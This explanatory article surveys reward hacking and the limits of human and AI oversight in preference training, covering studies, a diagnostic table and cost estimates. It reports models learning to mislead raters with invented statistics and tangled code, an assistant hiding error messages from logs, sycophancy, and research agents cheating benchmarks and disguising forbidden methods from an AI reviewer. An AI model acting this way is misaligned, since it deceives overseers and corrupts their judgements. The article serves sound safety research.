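An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share, such as a bias toward long summaries learned from the same raters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate the exploitation of reward models. It proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-n sampling that uses a single reward model without retraining it.

### KL limits and early stopping

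In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the widely used KL penalty had about the same true reward as those trained without it, at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the true reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have done. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early works if developers know when to stop. They can't tell from the learned reward, because it keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked, so they need people to judge answers from several saved versions of the policy. Wolf and colleagues had difficulty repairing overoptimised policies, which is another reason to keep the earlier versions.

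### Correcting a known bias

If developers know that a reward model favours length, they can estimate how much an extra sentence adds to the score and subtract that amount, or train the model to score length and content separately. Wolf and colleagues mention the second approach as a way to address length bias. Correcting for one feature doesn't remove other biases. It can also go too far, because some questions need long answers and a fixed penalty for length would lead the policy to leave out useful information. Comparing answers of similar length shows more clearly what raters value apart from length.

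### Written rubrics

With a rubric, raters answer specific questions instead of judging which answer is better. For the beach summary, a rater could check whether every statement is in the post, whether the summary mentions that this is a first date, and whether any sentence could be cut. This helps most when raters have been judging the wrong thing, and it shows which requirement an answer fails. A policy can still learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without serving its purpose.

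The GPT-4o case shows that a written standard has little effect if nobody measures whether the model meets it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. After withdrawing the update, the company said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. This is evidence about rubrics as a check before release, but it doesn't show how well they work as a reward during training.

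### Finding the fault

Since each remedy suits particular faults, developers should test for the cause before choosing one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward rises while people's ratings of new answers fall | The policy has moved beyond the answers that raters judged | Compare the reward model's accuracy on old pairs and on fresh ones |
| The reward model agrees with raters, but users complain | Raters were hurried, or answered the wrong question | Have experts or experienced users judge the same pairs with more time |
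| Answers get longer without saying more | The reward model or the raters favour length | Add empty sentences to some answers, then compare the change in score with raters' choices |
| The assistant agrees with whatever the user believes | Users' approval has too much weight in the reward | Ask the same question with opposite opinions attached, and retrain without the approval signal |
| Reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about new answers | There are too few comparisons of that kind | Collect judgements of those answers and see whether the scores converge |
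| The original policy does well, but a new one trained on the same reward fails | The comparisons include too little poor behaviour | Add comparisons from early in training, refit the reward and train another new policy |
| A few extreme scores account for most of the rise in reward | The reward model makes rare but enormous errors | Read the highest-scoring answers, then cap the scores and retrain |

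## When the work outgrows its judges

Most tests for a faulty reward model compare its scores with more reliable judgements, such as those of an expert with plenty of time. This gets harder as AI systems take on longer and more technical work. Developers may be unable to pay for enough expert judgements, or the experts may be unable to tell whether the work is right. More money solves the first problem but not necessarily the second, because experts who miss an error will keep missing it however many comparisons they make.

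### The price of expert judgement

In 2017, a person could judge two clips of an Atari game in a few seconds, and the labour for a whole game cost about $36. Harder material costs far more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which comes to $30 to $60 an hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced AI safety researchers $150 an hour to propose research ideas.

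Suppose a developer wants 12,000 comparisons of technical reports. An expert takes 30 minutes over each pair and earns $150 an hour, so each comparison costs $75. The developer also wants a test set of 500 randomly chosen pairs, each judged by two experts, and has to train 40 experts for ten hours each.

Active selection could reduce the number of comparisons needed for training. Melikidze and colleagues used it to match or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. If that held here, the costs would be as follows.

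| Cost | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | $900,000 | $150,000 |
| Test set | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Training the experts | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $1,035,000 | $285,000 |

The total cost falls by 72%, less than the 83% fall in training comparisons, because active selection doesn't reduce the cost of the random test set or of training the experts. It also doesn't make reports quicker to read. If the selection rule favours close comparisons and each takes 45 minutes, the total cost rises by $75,000. The one-sixth figure is also optimistic, since a language model supplied the labels in those experiments.

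Twelve thousand comparisons is a small dataset by the standards of published models. Chen and colleagues cite roughly 300,000 preference pairs for the open training recipe Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. At $75 each, Meta's comparisons would have cost $105 million.

### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when raters struggle to check the work. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare the raters' verdicts with those answers.

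In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO on two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. In the programming task, the model had to solve a problem in Python. A trial had shown that raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

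They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. These raters judged the model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The table shows how much more often they approved the trained model's answers, and how often they accepted wrong ones. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

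| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, and the raters put in no less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

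The trained reading model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and it no longer switched from one answer to the other partway through its argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so raters had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

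The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It works almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that the reading passages had been cut very short in training. They used GPT-4o to check the questions, and it judged that the cuts had made 86% to 88% of them unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

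Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt must also have made some difference.

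The original researchers defended their design in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique. They said they had withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read them, and that many companies have to shorten texts during training. That is a reasonable way to study uninformed judges, but the paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention withholding the passages.

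Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. The programming result holds up better than the reading results. About 30% of the problem descriptions were truncated during training, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

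The original study is therefore good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained against a judge who can't check its answers, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Raters who see only the log

Raters may also misjudge work because they can't see all of it. Many assistants now run commands and browse websites in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024) worked out what preference training does when the policy has access to everything that happened and the rater sees only some of it.

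In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log file. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. A working installation is worth 6 points, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −5. A failure with a hidden message is worth −6, because the user won't know anything needs fixing.

A rater who sees an empty log has to guess what happened. If they think it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried, they value the empty log at −3. A visible error gets −5, so the reward model learns to score hiding an error above showing it. A visible error would score higher only if the rater thought more than five in six empty logs came from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation, because the policy makes the rater overestimate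 how well it did.

The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy does worse work in order to prove that it did the work at all. Suppose another package always installs correctly, which is worth 6 points, but the normal log shows nothing when it does. A rater who thinks there is an even chance that this means success values it at 3 points. The assistant can instead produce a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but wastes a point's worth of the rater's time. The rater values this at 5 points and so prefers it to the quiet installation, even though it is actually worse.

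A more trusting rater doesn't solve the problem. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success, the rater values it at 5.4 points, which the assistant can earn by skipping the installation.

Lang and colleagues assumed that the same events always produce the same log and that developers have unlimited comparisons. They proved that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, it must show at least one of these two faults when compared with any truly best policy that looks worse. The result also applies to DPO.

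Developers who know how a rater interprets a silent log can correct for it. In four small tests with a simulated rater, training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, while ordinary training found it in none. In the remaining test, even unlimited comparisons could not provide all the information needed to train the reward model, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had switched off the error messages. Nobody knows exactly what each real rater believes about a silent log, so a more practical option is to pay for some judgements based on the complete record and combine them with cheaper ones based on the log.

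### AI judges with written principles

One way to get more judgements is to let a language model make them. Anthropic's researchers introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, which the researchers call a constitution, and the training then has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
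2. The model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, which the developers use for reinforcement learning.

People still compared responses for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. In the researchers' tests, raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm. It also explained why it objected to harmful requests, something Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant had little chance to learn.

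AI judges are now common in research. The judge in Melikidze and colleagues' work scores each answer out of five for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, then picks the answer with the higher average.

People still have to write the principles, decide which matters more when two conflict, and check a sample of the verdicts. AI judgements cost less than human ones, but they aren't necessarily more reliable. A model that can't tell whether a proof is valid won't learn to do so by being instructed to prefer valid proofs.

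### Dividing the labels between people and AI

A compromise, as in ADPO, is to let the model label the examples it probably gets right and have people label the rest. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this in several steps for mathematics and physics problems.

1. The model answers each problem eight times. The system treats the most common answer as the better one and the least common as the worse.
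2. If the most common answer turns up only a few times, the model is unsure. The system sends the least certain of these problems to an "oracle", meaning an expert judge.
3. The model can also be consistently wrong. The system therefore looks at problems with consistent answers and picks those least like the problems the oracle has already confirmed. These go to the oracle too.
4. The model's own labels stand for the remaining problems with consistent answers.
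5. The model invents new problems similar to the ones it has solved correctly, labels them in the same way, and trains on everything with a version of DPO.

The oracle judged 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best rival method. In the last round, more than 80% of the pairs picked by the search for consistent mistakes had the wrong label.

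Most of the advantage came from the free labels. When Xu and colleagues trained only on the pairs the oracle had judged, accuracy was 36.4%, below the best rival's. Free labels also depend on a model that is already fairly good. On competition mathematics, which Llama 3 could hardly do at first, CoAct was behind all its rivals after the first round, though it overtook them later.

The researchers derived a formula for how much the model's labels can help. Suppose there are N correct labels from the oracle and M labels from the model, and a share ε of the model's labels are wrong. Adding the model's labels should then divide the policy's shortfall by at least

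√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)²/N)

With 1,200 oracle labels and 10,000 from the model, 20% of them wrong, the formula gives √(1 + 3), or 2. It assumes that the model's mistakes are random. If the model makes the same mistake on every problem of a certain kind, a system trained on the extra labels learns that mistake.

The main experiments used GPT-5 as the oracle, with no people involved, and gave it the correct answers. GPT-5 did about as well without the answers. That is encouraging for problems GPT-5 can solve, but it doesn't show that the system would work on problems where the oracle is often wrong. In practice, CoAct would depend on the expert being right about the hardest cases, because those are the ones it sends to the expert.

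### Critiques that point out mistakes

A model can help the rater find faults instead of replacing the rater. It reads the answer and lists possible problems, and the rater checks each one. Checking a specific objection is often much easier than finding it. A rater who has no time to compare a summary with a 400-page report can still turn to page 212 to check a figure that the model flagged as wrong in the summary.

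In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read model-written critiques of summaries spotted about 50% more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to critique code. When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes made by a language model, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

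The rater still has to decide whether an objection is correct and whether it matters. A critique can't help with a mistake that the critic misses, and a critic built from the same model as the policy may well miss the same things. Wen and colleagues add that few studies have tested such aids on errors that mislead people, which are the ones raters most need help with.

### Splitting the work into parts

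When a piece of work is too long to judge, developers can divide it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this with whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, a rater only had to compare a summary with the short text it was based on.

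A model might summarize a 400-page report ten pages at a time, producing 40 summaries, then condense those into four, and those four into one. That makes 45 small tasks, and no rater has to read more than ten pages. In the experiment with books, the final summaries were usually sensible but rarely excellent. About 5% of the books got a summary as good as one written by a person.

One reason is that small losses add up. If an important fact has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only an 86% chance of surviving three in a row. Another is that some faults can't be seen in any single part. If page 380 withdraws a claim made on page 20, two raters can each approve an accurate summary of their own ten pages, and the final summary may still present the claim as true. Splitting the work therefore depends on people's judgement of each part and on somebody's judgement that good parts will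 make a good whole.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because the opposing model can win by pointing it out. If so, the judge can know less than the debaters and still pick the right answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Only the debaters had read the passage. They could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

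The reward models in Wen and colleagues' study were not given the passage either, but they also had no opponent to expose false arguments and no way to check quotations. Training against them produced false arguments that people believed.

The program only confirms that the quoted words are in the text, so the judge still has to decide which argument is better. Reading questions suit debate because a sentence from the passage often settles them. When a dispute depends on a long calculation or a prediction, the debaters may have nothing so short to quote.

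### Rewards that a program can check

For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the human judge during training with a program that checks the answers. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the program's results.

The result depends on how much the program checks. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also automatic, but it used only the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

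People decide what the tests should cover and whether a program that passes them does what users need. A program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, because most tests don't check for that.

### Automated research as a test case

AI safety research shows the limits of automatic checks, because some of it is easy to measure and some is very hard. Chen and colleagues worked on the measurable part, using AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the result on several public benchmarks, and tried again.

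The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because their best method came from about 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop their ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour.

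The benchmarks replaced a human judge, and people had chosen them and inspected samples by hand. The agents sometimes tried to get around the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer, another AI model. None of these attempts became a reported result.

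The benchmarks also failed to flag some declines in performance. Scores for following instructions fell for each of the ten best methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because each drop was within the margin of error.

Much of safety research has no benchmark to measure progress against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 53% of pairs of proposals, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among verdicts they felt strongly confident about after discussion.

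The final test has 92 pairs, all with a clear difference in score. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Most models, including some that are excellent at other work, did not clearly beat guessing.

One reader of *TASTE* estimated in a comment that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models used little text to reason and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have led to good research. Still, current models are poor substitutes for the expert when no score shows whether they have succeeded, whereas the agents did well on the ten measurable failures, which had such a score.

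### Can judgement keep up?

Researchers disagree about what will happen as models improve. Optimists think the same progress that makes the work harder to judge also makes better critics, debaters and assistants, so people with good tools will still be able to judge it. If they are right, assisted raters will accept no more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one, and better debaters will lead to more accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues' results fit the prediction about debaters.

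Some work on weak supervision is also encouraging. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat data, where 100% would match training on the correct labels. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. But the agents could measure their progress only because the correct labels existed.

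On the pessimistic view, approval stops tracking quality once judges can no longer evaluate the work. Training then keeps raising approval while correctness stays flat or falls, and raters accept more wrong answers after each round. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not secretly working against them. They only need to make the kinds of mistakes that people don't notice. On this view, warning signs such as disagreement among raters may also be missing, because raters who all fall for the same argument will agree with one another.

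The evidence so far supports each view on different tasks. Aids to judgement help when they reduce a hard question to something a person can look up, such as a quotation, a line of code or a figure on a particular page. There is much less evidence that they help with work whose quality shows only later, such as a research plan. Most tests of these aids also used answers from models that had not been trained to get high ratings from people using the aids. A model trained on ratings from people who read critiques might learn to make mistakes that the critiques miss.

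Developers can test the two predictions on their own systems by mixing tasks with known answers into the raters' ordinary work, without saying which they are, and counting how many wrong answers the raters accept before and after each round of training. With 200 wrong answers from each version of the policy, a rise in the share accepted from 30% to 48%, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, would be far too large to be due to chance. For the hardest work, developers may have to take the known answers from problems that took experts weeks to settle, and hope that raters make similar mistakes on unsettled problems.
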